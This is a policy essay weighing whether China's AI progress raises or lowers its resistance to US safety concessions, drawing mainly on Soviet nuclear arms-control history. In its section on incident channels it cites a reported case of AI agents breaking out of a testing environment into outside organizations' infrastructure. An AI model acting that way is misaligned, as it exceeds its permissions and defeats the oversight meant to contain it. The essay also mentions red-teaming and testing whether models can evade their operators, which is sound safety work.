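# Whether Chinese AI Progress Lowers or Raises Beijing's Resistance to Safety Concessions

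## The question and the two opposed predictions

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence systems, and since May 2024 their governments have talked, with long gaps, about reducing the dangers of those systems. Any agreement would probably require safety concessions from Beijing. These are steps that reduce AI risk but limit Beijing's freedom of action, and that Beijing takes at American request or in exchange for an American step. Chinese AI has meanwhile moved closer to the best American systems, which could make Beijing more or less willing to concede. One prediction, the confidence view, is that this success lowers Beijing's resistance because a strong state can concede without appearing to yield. The other, the expectations view, is that success raises resistance because the public and the elite come to expect victory.

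American policy depends on which of these two predictions is closer to the truth. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) describes one camp in Washington that doubts dialogue is useful and expects progress only if the Chinese side is desperate. If that camp is right, holding China back also helps safety diplomacy. But if weakness makes Beijing refuse, holding China back could delay the agreement Washington wants.

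The talks concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In May 2026 these included Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Singer (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that these two models had found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and predicted that Chinese models would soon do the same. The gap between American and Chinese models was already shrinking in April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Brundage and Werner (2025) wrote then, in *America First Meets Safety First*, that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones some months later. Near-parity means being close enough to the leader that neither side expects the gap alone to decide the contest. A country can believe it has reached near-parity before any measurement shows it,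 or reach it without noticing.

Washington tries to keep the gap open mainly through export controls, which since October 2022 have restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. They bear most heavily on accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. Washington has since revised the rules, sometimes loosening them. The Trump administration licensed Nvidia to sell its H20 accelerator to China, a decision that Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes as an attempt to return to the time before October 2022. In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of high-end chips in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. According to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), Chinese authorities themselves reportedly meant to limit sales of some of those chips. Brundage and Werner judged that the controls had slowed China's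 catching up but could only delay very powerful Chinese AI.

### What Beijing might concede

Possible concessions fall into five levels, each more demanding than the last, starting with talks and joint statements. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts how Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024, at their last bilateral meeting as leaders, that a human being and not an AI system should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. A statement like that is a small concession because neither side has to accept inspections or limit its AI research.

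Incident channels are official lines through which one government can warn the other of an AI accident or ask about one. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* backs such a proposal by Kyle Chan, a China expert at the Brookings Institution, which includes sharing limited information about misuse and safety incidents. To show why both governments might want a channel, Singer cites an OpenAI incident in which AI agents broke out of their testing environment and got into the internal infrastructure of outside organizations. If a Chinese company is the next accidental victim of an American model, Beijing will want an explanation from Washington, as Washington would if the roles were reversed. The drawback is that each side would have to be candid about its own failures.

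On the third level, shared testing, the two sides compare methods for finding out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as discover a new pathogen or evade its operators. Singer suggests that they discuss how to organize red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but withhold their techniques for extracting sensitive data. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep the current dialogue at roughly this level, as an exchange of technical practice without negotiation or discussion of export controls. Even this would carry some risk for each side because, as Sheehan (2026) observes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, testing for a capability may differ only slightly from learning how to build it.

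Verification is a much bigger concession, because it means letting the other side check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. A less intrusive method would confirm each chip's rough location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Another would re-run part of a data center's declared work to check that the declaration was true. Most of these methods need years of research, and Scher and Thiergart expect physical access to substitute for the missing technology. Early verification would therefore be more intrusive than later verification, and so a bigger concession.

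Limits on development are at the top. A treaty might cap the computing power used in any one training run, which Scher and Thiergart use as an imperfect proxy for danger. It might also require a slowdown, meaning a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, short of a full halt. Such limits would normally need verification, so in practice Beijing would have to accept both.

Many of the measures that make Chinese AI safer fall on none of these levels, because China adopts them for its own reasons. Sheehan calls China's AI rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. They include mandatory registration and testing of models, labels on AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. They began as a way to protect the state's control of information. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of official Chinese statements, cites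 a third version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2026. China also has a safety body, CnAISDA, whose creation Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. We therefore can't infer much about Beijing's resistance to Washington from a new Chinese safety rule, or conclude from a refusal to negotiate that Beijing is indifferent to the risks.

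Some American specialists would rather keep AI safety separate from export controls. Sheehan thinks a dialogue in which China offers more on safety in return for looser controls would fail, because real progress requires a sustained desire to solve the problem, which a half-hearted concession would not create. Singer also rejects this trade, known as "chips for safety." Their position is reasonable, but it limits what Washington can offer.

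### The confidence view

The confidence view begins with a weaker party's suspicion of arms control. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Panda (2020), in *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control*, that China's geopolitical strategists regard arms control as a tool the stronger party often uses to undermine the weaker one's security. They therefore see even an invitation to negotiate as part of the competition.

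Part of the suspicion is about lock-in, where an agreement that stops both sides where they are keeps the weaker one in second place. Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, studied a decade of Chinese assessments of nuclear arms control and found that many strategists saw American proposals as a trap to preserve American superiority. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will likewise not agree to a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently second.

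A weaker party also has more reason to hide its capabilities. The Chinese analysts whom Hiim and Trøan studied feared that greater transparency about nuclear forces would undermine deterrence, which for a small arsenal depends partly on the enemy's uncertainty. Inspections of data centers would create a similar problem, because Washington could use an exact count of China's accelerators to judge how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them.

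How an agreement looks also matters. Hiim and Trøan warn that American pressure to join talks may backfire, because Chinese leaders find it politically difficult to give in. A leader who signs while visibly behind risks being accused of having had no choice, however good the terms are.

Strength should ease all of these concerns. If China were near the frontier, a freeze would preserve near parity, inspectors would find no embarrassing shortage, and signing would look like a bargain between equals. The obvious precedent is the Soviet Union, which signed the SALT arms limits after drawing roughly level with the United States. Zhao's lecture slides on Chinese nuclear thinking state the principle as "Equal negotiations require equal/similar capabilities." Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* reports a stronger version from an analyst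 named Wu, who argues that a larger arsenal will force China to accept the importance of reducing nuclear risk.

Most of this evidence comes from the nuclear field, and it explains why a weaker China refuses concessions better than it shows whether a stronger China would agree to them. The claim that a stronger China would agree is an inference, and there is reason to be wary of it. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, finds that Chinese leaders have long valued nuclear weapons for the status they bring, and that they hope strength will compel the United States to accept a peaceful relationship. Although this seems to support the confidence view, Zhao attributes the current buildup to ambition as well as insecurity, and success may increase China's ambition even as it makes the country feel more secure.

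### The expectations view

On the expectations view, a run of technical successes raises hopes of overtaking the United States, both among the public and among the officials, officers and executives whose budgets and careers depend on the race. A government that has encouraged such hopes would then have to explain why it agreed to stop short of winning. Censorship can soften public disappointment, but it is much less effective with a ministry or company that has already built its plans around victory.

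Success also gives a country more to lose by accepting limits. A country with no prospect of leading gives up little if it accepts a cap on training runs, but one that expects to lead in three years gives up that lead. The second country also has a reason to stall even if it likes the idea of a treaty, because it expects to bargain from a better position later.

The last step is that the less China depends on American goods and goodwill, the less Washington can offer for a concession or take away after a refusal. There were signs of this at the Beijing summit of May 2026, where the two sides did not discuss chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed this partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting relief as it pushed for self-sufficiency. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) noted that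 China had itself been restricting imports of American chips. Goodwill also seems to have little effect. Trump has made notable conciliatory gestures toward Xi in his second term, but Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, finds that Beijing has not let down its guard.

How much the loss of leverage matters depends on how Washington meant to use that leverage. If American negotiators follow Sheehan and Singer and refuse to trade chips for safety, China's indifference to American chips only removes an offer they would not have made. But Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to restrict trade to bring China into a mutual deal on pacing, and that threat weakens as China learns to replace more imports.

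At that same summit, Beijing agreed to resume government talks on AI, which fits poorly with the expectations view. But talks are the least demanding level of concession, and a government that expected to win could still agree to them.

### Two rival explanations

A trailing country may want limits more than anyone, because they would bind the leader. Like the expectations view, this view has resistance rising with success, but it explains the rise by a country's relative position alone, without public hopes or national pride. Scher and Thiergart describe an extreme case among their hypothetical futures. An American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can automate almost all remote work, at a time when the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China, fearing that the system will improve itself far beyond human level, threatens war. To avoid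 war, the two governments agree that China will verify that American development is moving slowly. The monitoring is mostly one-directional because China has so little computing power to monitor. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

Scher and Thiergart offer this as a plausible story but do not call it their main forecast. American skeptics of arms control describe a less dramatic form of the same motive. The National Institute for Public Policy writes, "Slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage." If so, some Chinese enthusiasm for limits would be an attempt to catch up and should fade as the gap closes.

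The other rival explanation is that Beijing's answer depends on what is requested and who requests it, not on relative strength. In the interview with Panda, Zhao said that a blank commitment to a vague idea of three-way arms control looked intimidating to Beijing, but that concrete proposals in areas of clear common interest had better prospects. For instance, China appeared quite interested in managing military crises. Its later white paper on arms control shows a similar pattern. It emphasizes fairness and risk reduction but avoids commitments on transparency and numerical limits, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*.

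Hiim and Trøan expected Beijing to find a discussion among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council harder to ignore than a bilateral American demand, because Chinese strategists worry about being isolated. Brundage and Werner argue that Chinese leaders may cut corners on safety if they think the United States is pursuing AI to threaten Communist Party rule, and that reassuring them would give them more room for precaution. Neither effect requires a change in China's relative strength.

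### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers, of which only the relative sizes matter, shows where the explanations differ. In this example, Beijing accepts a request if it values the risk reduction more than the strategic loss plus the political harm of seeming to yield. Assuming the confidence view is right about appearances, the political harm falls from 5 to 2 as China catches up.

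| Request | China's position | Value of risk reduction | Strategic cost | Political cost | Total cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Far behind | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Refuses |
| Incident channel | Near-parity | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Accepts |
| Limit on training runs, if lock-in is the main cost | Far behind | 13 | 11 | 5 | 16 | Refuses |
| Limit on training runs, if lock-in is the main cost | Near-parity | 13 | 6 | 2 | 8 | Accepts |
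| Limit on training runs, if lost victory is the main cost | Far behind | 13 | 7 | 5 | 12 | Accepts |
| Limit on training runs, if lost victory is the main cost | Near-parity | 13 | 13 | 2 | 15 | Refuses |

Beijing has almost no strategic objection to the incident channel, so its answer depends on pride, and progress turns a refusal into an acceptance. For a limit on training runs, the answer depends on how progress changes the strategic objection. If Beijing mostly fears being stuck in second place, that objection weakens as the gap closes. If it mostly regrets the victory it would forgo, the objection grows, and here it grows by more than the political objection shrinks. Both mechanisms could be at work in the same government, in which case progress would make Beijing more willing to accept concessions that require little strategic sacrifice and less willing to accept those that require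 a lot.

The same sum can represent the rival explanations. A limit that mainly binds the leader has a negative strategic cost for the country behind. If that cost is minus 4, the total cost to a trailing China is 1, and it would sign even if it cared very little about AI risk. If the United Nations, rather than Washington, proposed the incident channel, the political cost might drop from 5 to 2 while China was still far behind. China's answer would then change without any AI progress.

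The value of risk reduction may also change. As Chinese models become more capable, they also become more dangerous to China, and Singer saw signs by May 2026 that Chinese researchers were taking extreme risks more seriously. If the value in the last row rose from 13 to 16, Beijing would accept the limit even though it hoped to win. An observer might then mistakenly attribute Beijing's acceptance to confidence rather than to fear of the risks.

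### What one would observe

If the confidence view is right, Beijing should become more willing to make safety concessions once it comes to see itself as stronger. Perceived near-parity should matter more than measured near-parity. Chinese officials who refuse concessions should complain about inequality, and complain less as the gap narrows. A setback, such as tighter export controls that do serious damage, should make Beijing more resistant.

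The expectations view implies the reverse timing. After successes, Beijing would harden its positions and lose interest in American offers that once appealed to it, and more officials and commentators would talk of winning. Beijing would be more willing to deal after a setback.

If the country that is behind wants limits most, Beijing would soften when it falls behind and also propose limits itself. It would aim them at whatever the United States has most of, such as computing power, and lose interest as it catches up. If Beijing's answer depends on what is asked and who asks, it could accept talks and refuse inspections in the same month, or agree in a UN forum to something it has refused Washington.

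Agreement to hold talks is weak evidence for any of these, since all of them allow for it. A change in Beijing's answer to the same request, particularly one about verification or limits, would be stronger evidence, provided that neither the danger nor the American terms had changed much in between.

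## The Soviet Union: arms agreements before and after nuclear parity

Supporters of the confidence view most often cite the Soviet Union, whose record fits the view only in part. In March 1964, the Soviet delegate in Geneva denounced an American plan to freeze missile forces. In May 1972, after catching up with the United States in long-range missiles, Moscow signed a similar freeze. But Moscow had also signed nuclear agreements in 1963, when it was far behind, and it did not agree to let foreign inspectors into its missile bases until 1987, long after it had caught up.

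### Refusals from far behind

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities in every country and inspect for violations. No government could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

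Soviet leaders objected to that order of events and wanted a ban on atomic weapons first. In October, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the General Assembly that the plan was a device to preserve the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had no chance of being adopted, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

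Lock-in explains much of this refusal, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop before building its first bomb, while American scientists already knew how to make more. But better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb and did not expect President Truman to give up the American ones.

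Moscow did soften its stated position. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin approved a new proposal for permanent international control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Agreeing to inspection in principle committed Moscow to little while nobody had agreed on where the inspectors would go.

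The pattern continued in the 1950s. President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 would have let each country photograph the other's territory from the air. Moscow rejected it as spying, and in 1957 it rejected American proposals to end, under inspection, both nuclear tests and the production of bomb material. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Open Skies would have given the United States a great deal of intelligence when Soviet security depended on hiding the country's relative weakness. A refusal would also have given Washington a propaganda victory. These refusals are weaker evidence than they look, because American officials sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have accepted at home, confident that Moscow would say no.

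### Why a weaker country fears inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains such refusals by a trade-off between transparency and security. A country tempted to cheat will keep to a limit only if the other side's monitoring would probably catch it. But inspectors who search for forbidden weapons also learn where the permitted ones are and how to attack them. If the monitoring one side needs would make the other too vulnerable, the two cannot agree, even when both would gain from a limit.

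In their model one country may arm secretly while the other watches. If the watching country relies only on its own spies and satellites, an agreement is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the agreement saves the two countries by preventing an arms race or a war. The cheater pays k for a round of secret arming, which succeeds with probability λ. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished. If the round fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to win.

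Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 60, λ is 0.1, k is 1 and δ is 0.9. The agreement then works only if the chance of detection is at least 43 percent. Spies who catch 20 percent of attempts to cheat would not be enough, but satellites that catch 80 percent would make an agreement possible without inspectors.

Inspectors also raise the chance of detecting a violation, but what they learn improves the inspecting country's prospects in a war or an arms race. If it improves them too much, the inspecting country gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. The other country can foresee this, so it refuses to let the inspectors in.

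The argument applies to strong countries too. In the 1980s American officials decided they could not accept their own proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. But countries can also have reason to hide weakness. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty, which opposed inspections in 1932 because stocks of war material had fallen so low that Britain was safe only while other countries did not know. The Soviet Union had a similar problem in the 1950s and early 1960s. Its force was so small that a precise map of its bases could have helped the United States destroy most of it in a first strike, and American officials in 1963 thought this was Moscow's main worry about inspectors. Moscow was more willing to accept on-site inspection where no military secret was at risk, as it did in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

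A larger and better protected force ought to reduce this fear. A declassified American review in the National Security Archive found that the rapid Soviet buildup of hardened, dispersed missiles had given Moscow a deterrent it should have high confidence in. An enemy who knows the position of every silo may still be unable to destroy enough of them to prevent retaliation. This is the most concrete reason to think that strength makes concessions easier. If strength were enough, Moscow should have become willing to accept inspectors around 1970.

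### Two agreements made while behind

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States had about 28,000 warheads that year and the Soviet Union about 4,000, according to widely cited estimates.

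Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty soon after withdrawing missiles from Cuba under American pressure. This timing fits poorly with the confidence view, which expects a setback to stiffen resistance. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that the failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation had exhausted itself. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that Western military power had made the treaty possible. He also argued to the Senate that the treaty might increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the treaty still allowed.

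Moscow had other reasons to sign the test ban. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, links it to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany. A country that gave up atmospheric tests would find it much harder to develop a bomb, and the talks produced an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear while Moscow left West Berlin alone. The treaty therefore gave Moscow something it had wanted for years, and the missile crisis had also shown both leaders how close they could come to war.

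The Soviet Union also gave up little in these agreements. A hotline revealed no military secrets, and each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its borders. The two sides left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on inspections. So the Soviet Union, while much weaker than the United States, accepted measures that needed no inspectors but refused a ban that did. This is evidence against any version of the confidence view in which pride keeps a trailing country from making even small concessions, but it doesn't show whether strength matters for larger ones.

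The Soviet Union may also have been less far behind than the warhead totals suggest. By the time of the treaty, according to Cameron, President Kennedy had realized that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. By that standard, Moscow may already have been close to parity with a seventh as many warheads as the United States. But Kennedy had told Adenauer in November 1962 that the United States had won the Cuban confrontation because of its superior conventional and nuclear forces, so American leaders did not hold one settled view of how much the gap mattered.

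### From a refused freeze to a signed one

The American plan of 1964 would have frozen both sides' bombers, missiles and missile defenses at existing levels, subject to inspection. N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Attack On Missile Freeze Plan* reports that Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, called the plan an excuse for the United States to concentrate on medium-range and tactical weapons and complained that it would leave enormous stockpiles untouched. The freeze would also have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States.

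President Johnson pressed for a strategic arms agreement again in the last two years of his term. A State Department history describes relations as close to frozen for much of 1965 to 1967, after Soviet leaders reacted with hostility to the escalation in Vietnam. But the war cannot fully explain why Moscow delayed serious arms talks, because it was still going on when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. By then the Soviet missile force was approaching the size of the American one. Cameron quotes the historian Vladislav Zubok, who writes that Moscow wanted to turn its growing power into "the coin of international diplomacy and prestige." That is close to what the confidence view predicts.

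In Moscow on May 26, 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements. One was the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched missiles. The text and official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) give these numbers:

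| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| ICBM launchers, existing or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the starting level | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine missile launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its starting number of submarine launchers only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. The United States, for instance, could add 54 submarine launchers by giving up 54 old ICBM launchers.

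The Soviet Union thus had about 38 percent more launchers, yet both governments treated the result as rough parity. The main reason was MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. A force of 1,000 missiles with three warheads each can threaten more targets than 1,600 missiles with one each. The United States led in MIRV, and the Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 such warheads when the agreement expired in 1977. The freeze also left out bombers, where the United States was ahead. Widely cited estimates for 1972 put total warheads, including short-range weapons, at roughly 26,500 for the United States and 14,500 for the Soviet Union.

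The agreement also stopped a Soviet buildup that was faster than the American one. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points for defending the deal in Washington, says that the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. The United States had no comparable program close to completion, so its negotiators conceded a Soviet lead in launchers that it had no immediate plans to match.

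The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited missile defenses. A country with effective defenses might strike first and hope to stop the weakened retaliation, so leaving both countries exposed reduced the temptation to attack. Each side could defend only two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with their centers at least 1,300 kilometers apart. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

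Moscow worried most about missile defense, where American technology was ahead, while Nixon wanted to halt the Soviet missile buildup. In May 1971 they agreed to combine limits on both. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration used the ABM Treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. Soviet interest in the treaty also fits the idea that a trailing country wants limits because they bind the leader. Moscow could have had both a leader's and a trailing country's motives, since it was ahead in launchers but behind in defenses and MIRVs.

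Three days later the leaders signed a statement on their political relations. The text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Basic Principles of Relations Between the United States of America* (1972), says that peaceful relations require each side to recognize the other's security interests "based on the principle of equality," and rejects efforts to gain unilateral advantage at the other's expense. In *On Soviet-American Relations* (1973), Georgii Arbatov, the director of Moscow's institute for the study of the United States, welcomed these clauses as a contrast with the old American insistence on military superiority. Soviet officials saw this recognition of equality as one of their gains from the summit.

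SALT I is still an imperfect test of the confidence view because Washington had dropped its 1964 demand for inspectors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the agreement relied on satellites for verification. Coe and Vaynman think that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded where the earlier freeze had failed. That explains why Washington could accept a deal without inspectors, but Moscow also needed a reason to accept the numbers. Satellites and parity were probably both necessary, since by 1972 a freeze no longer made Moscow permanently inferior, as it would have in 1964.

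American politics had changed as well. Opposition to the Vietnam War had spread to new weapons, and in August 1969 Nixon's missile defense program survived in the Senate by a single vote. By late 1970 Nixon badly needed a diplomatic success. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that domestic upheaval can make agreements between adversaries possible. Much of the upheaval here was in the United States, which makes it harder to attribute the agreement solely to a change in Soviet confidence.

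### Soviet conduct after parity

Competition continued despite equality. In the same article Arbatov wrote that the world's alignment of forces was still shifting in favor of socialism and that relations with capitalist countries would remain "relations of struggle." In the early 1970s senior Soviet officers, including the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, began to write that the armed forces had a "liberating mission" to support revolutionary movements abroad. Brezhnev told the party congress in February 1976 that what Soviet writers called the correlation of forces was shifting in their favor.

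American intelligence analysts noticed the change in tone. An estimate from the mid-1970s, in the State Department's historical series, records two views. Some analysts thought Soviet leaders considered decisive strategic superiority a practical goal and expected to move closer to it over the next ten years. Others thought Soviet leaders had a more open mind about what they could achieve, but these analysts also saw growing Soviet confidence, which they attributed mainly to parity in strategic forces.

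Soviet actions abroad also grew bolder. In 1975 and 1976 Moscow supplied weapons to the Marxist side in Angola's civil war and supported the Cuban troops fighting for it. In 1977 and 1978 it airlifted arms to Ethiopia, where Cuban troops helped drive Somali forces out of the Ogaden region. In December 1979 the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan. Moscow also kept modernizing its missiles, and by 1975 it was deploying the SS-18, a new heavy missile. The Interim Agreement allowed this but limited how much silos could be enlarged. Nixon's administration was also pursuing MIRVs, a new submarine missile and a new bomber, so modernization alone is weak evidence of Soviet ambitions.

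Brezhnev and President Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. It set a common ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250, and would have required the Soviet Union to dismantle about 250. Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never ratified it. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the damage had begun earlier, in Ethiopia, and the National Security Archive quotes his line that SALT "was buried in the sands of Ogaden."

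These events only partly support the expectations view. At parity, Soviet leaders talked more of winning and took more risks in Africa and Afghanistan. But in the arms talks they moved from a freeze that let them keep more launchers than the United States to an equal ceiling that required cuts. Soviet success undermined arms control through its effect on American opinion. Soviet conduct elsewhere made senators and voters less willing to accept SALT II, which Moscow had already signed, and the Senate never ratified it.

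### Did parity cause the boldness?

In *After Afghanistan, What*, published in Commentary, Edward Luttwak argued that from 1975 Moscow used its new nuclear strength as cover for the ships, aircraft and weapons shipments that supported Cuban and Vietnamese troops in combat. The United States, he argued, had lost the superiority that might have made such operations too dangerous. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator who became a leading critic of SALT II, saw the invasion of Afghanistan in a similar way. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a study of his career, the invasion was an example of the Soviet risk-taking he had warned would follow as American strength eroded.

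Other events at the time complicate this explanation. Rodman, a former American official, discusses Brezhnev's 1976 boast alongside the American defeat in Indochina, a recession and Watergate. Henry Kissinger, in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, blamed divisions in Washington for growing Soviet expansion and denied that SALT was responsible. A Soviet leader in 1975 might reasonably have expected little American resistance in Angola regardless of how many missiles each side had.

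Other accounts question how confident Soviet leaders were. A contributor to a Hoover Institution volume describes them as insecure throughout the period, always watching American moves and preoccupied with keeping parity. The decision to invade Afghanistan also suggests that they did not feel free to act. According to War on the Rocks' *Moscow's Clients from Kabul to Damascus*, the Politburo opposed intervention until the last moment, partly because it wanted to save what remained of détente, and the chief of the general staff argued against it.

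Earlier Soviet behavior is also hard to reconcile with Luttwak's argument. Khrushchev issued ultimatums over Berlin in 1958 and 1961 and put missiles in Cuba in 1962, when the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons. Each of these acts was more dangerous than anything Moscow did in Angola. After reaching parity, the Soviet Union signed agreements that settled Berlin's status and Germany's postwar borders. Cameron notes that it did not use its new strength to reopen the Berlin question. The CIA (1972) likewise judged that détente obliged Moscow to act with relative restraint in Eastern Europe, because severe repression might spoil its overtures to the West.

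Parity probably made Soviet leaders more willing to act in distant conflicts, where they could expect the United States to stay out, but the record does not support a general rule that it made them reckless. They also saw no contradiction between arms talks and competition in Africa, since Soviet doctrine had always combined the two. Americans who had expected the Soviet Union to show restraint everywhere in return for being recognized as an equal felt cheated.

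### The inspectors arrive late

Moscow finally accepted intrusive inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles of that range. Satellites could count fixed silos, but they couldn't reliably count these missiles, which were small and moved on trucks. The negotiators limited what inspectors could see so that they could verify the ban without exposing other military secrets. The treaty allowed permanent monitoring of only one production facility in each country. The Soviet facility also made a permitted missile, so American inspectors there used a scanner that distinguished it from the banned one without revealing its technical details.

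The Soviet leadership also came to see inspection as less dangerous. According to Coe and Vaynman, Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues decided that the military was resisting inspection largely to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but would barely affect the balance of power.

By then the Soviet Union had been at parity for some fifteen years, and its broader position was getting worse. Its largest concession on verification came under a new leader who wanted to reform a struggling economy, rather than near the peak of Soviet self-assurance in the mid-1970s, as a strict confidence view would imply. A secure nuclear force may still have been a precondition, because inspectors could then do little harm, but a long period of parity had not been enough to make Moscow admit them.

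### Counting missiles and measuring AI

The SALT negotiators limited launchers because each side could count the other's by satellite. A silo is large and does not move, and a missile submarine spends a long time in the shipyard. In the Interim Agreement, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment against them. But satellite images could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so the competition shifted to warhead numbers.

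AI has no unit as easy to count as a launcher. The closest is probably the accelerator chip. A satellite can find a large data center, but it cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or serving an online shop. Engineers can also get more capability from the same chips by improving their algorithms, much as MIRVs put more warheads on the same launchers. The inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe could reduce this uncertainty, but they would bring back the problem of on-site access, which satellites had allowed Nixon and Brezhnev to avoid. A finished model is also much easier to copy and hide than a missile.

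Coe and Vaynman's account of the years between the world wars offers a closer parallel to AI. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards, but failed to limit air forces, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because they could not verify where the civilian industry ended. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how states can restrain military competition across different technologies without giving up valuable civilian uses. This problem is severe for AI because the same model can write commercial software and search for weaknesses in another country's networks.

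A lead may also matter more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. Once both superpowers could retaliate after a first strike, a few hundred more missiles added little, which is partly why they could accept unequal numbers. If AI systems can speed up the development of their successors, a lead of a few months might grow instead of fading, and the trailing country could see a freeze that preserved such a lead as permanent defeat. Still, Cameron points out that American governments kept pursuing a technological edge in nuclear weapons even when its military value was doubtful, because they thought allies and rivals would notice who was ahead.

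Soviet leaders knew roughly when they had caught up with the United States because both governments were counting the same launchers. Beijing has no comparable measure for AI, since public tests compare only the models that companies have released, and companies may have stronger ones they haven't released.

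## China's growing nuclear arsenal and its refusal to join arms talks

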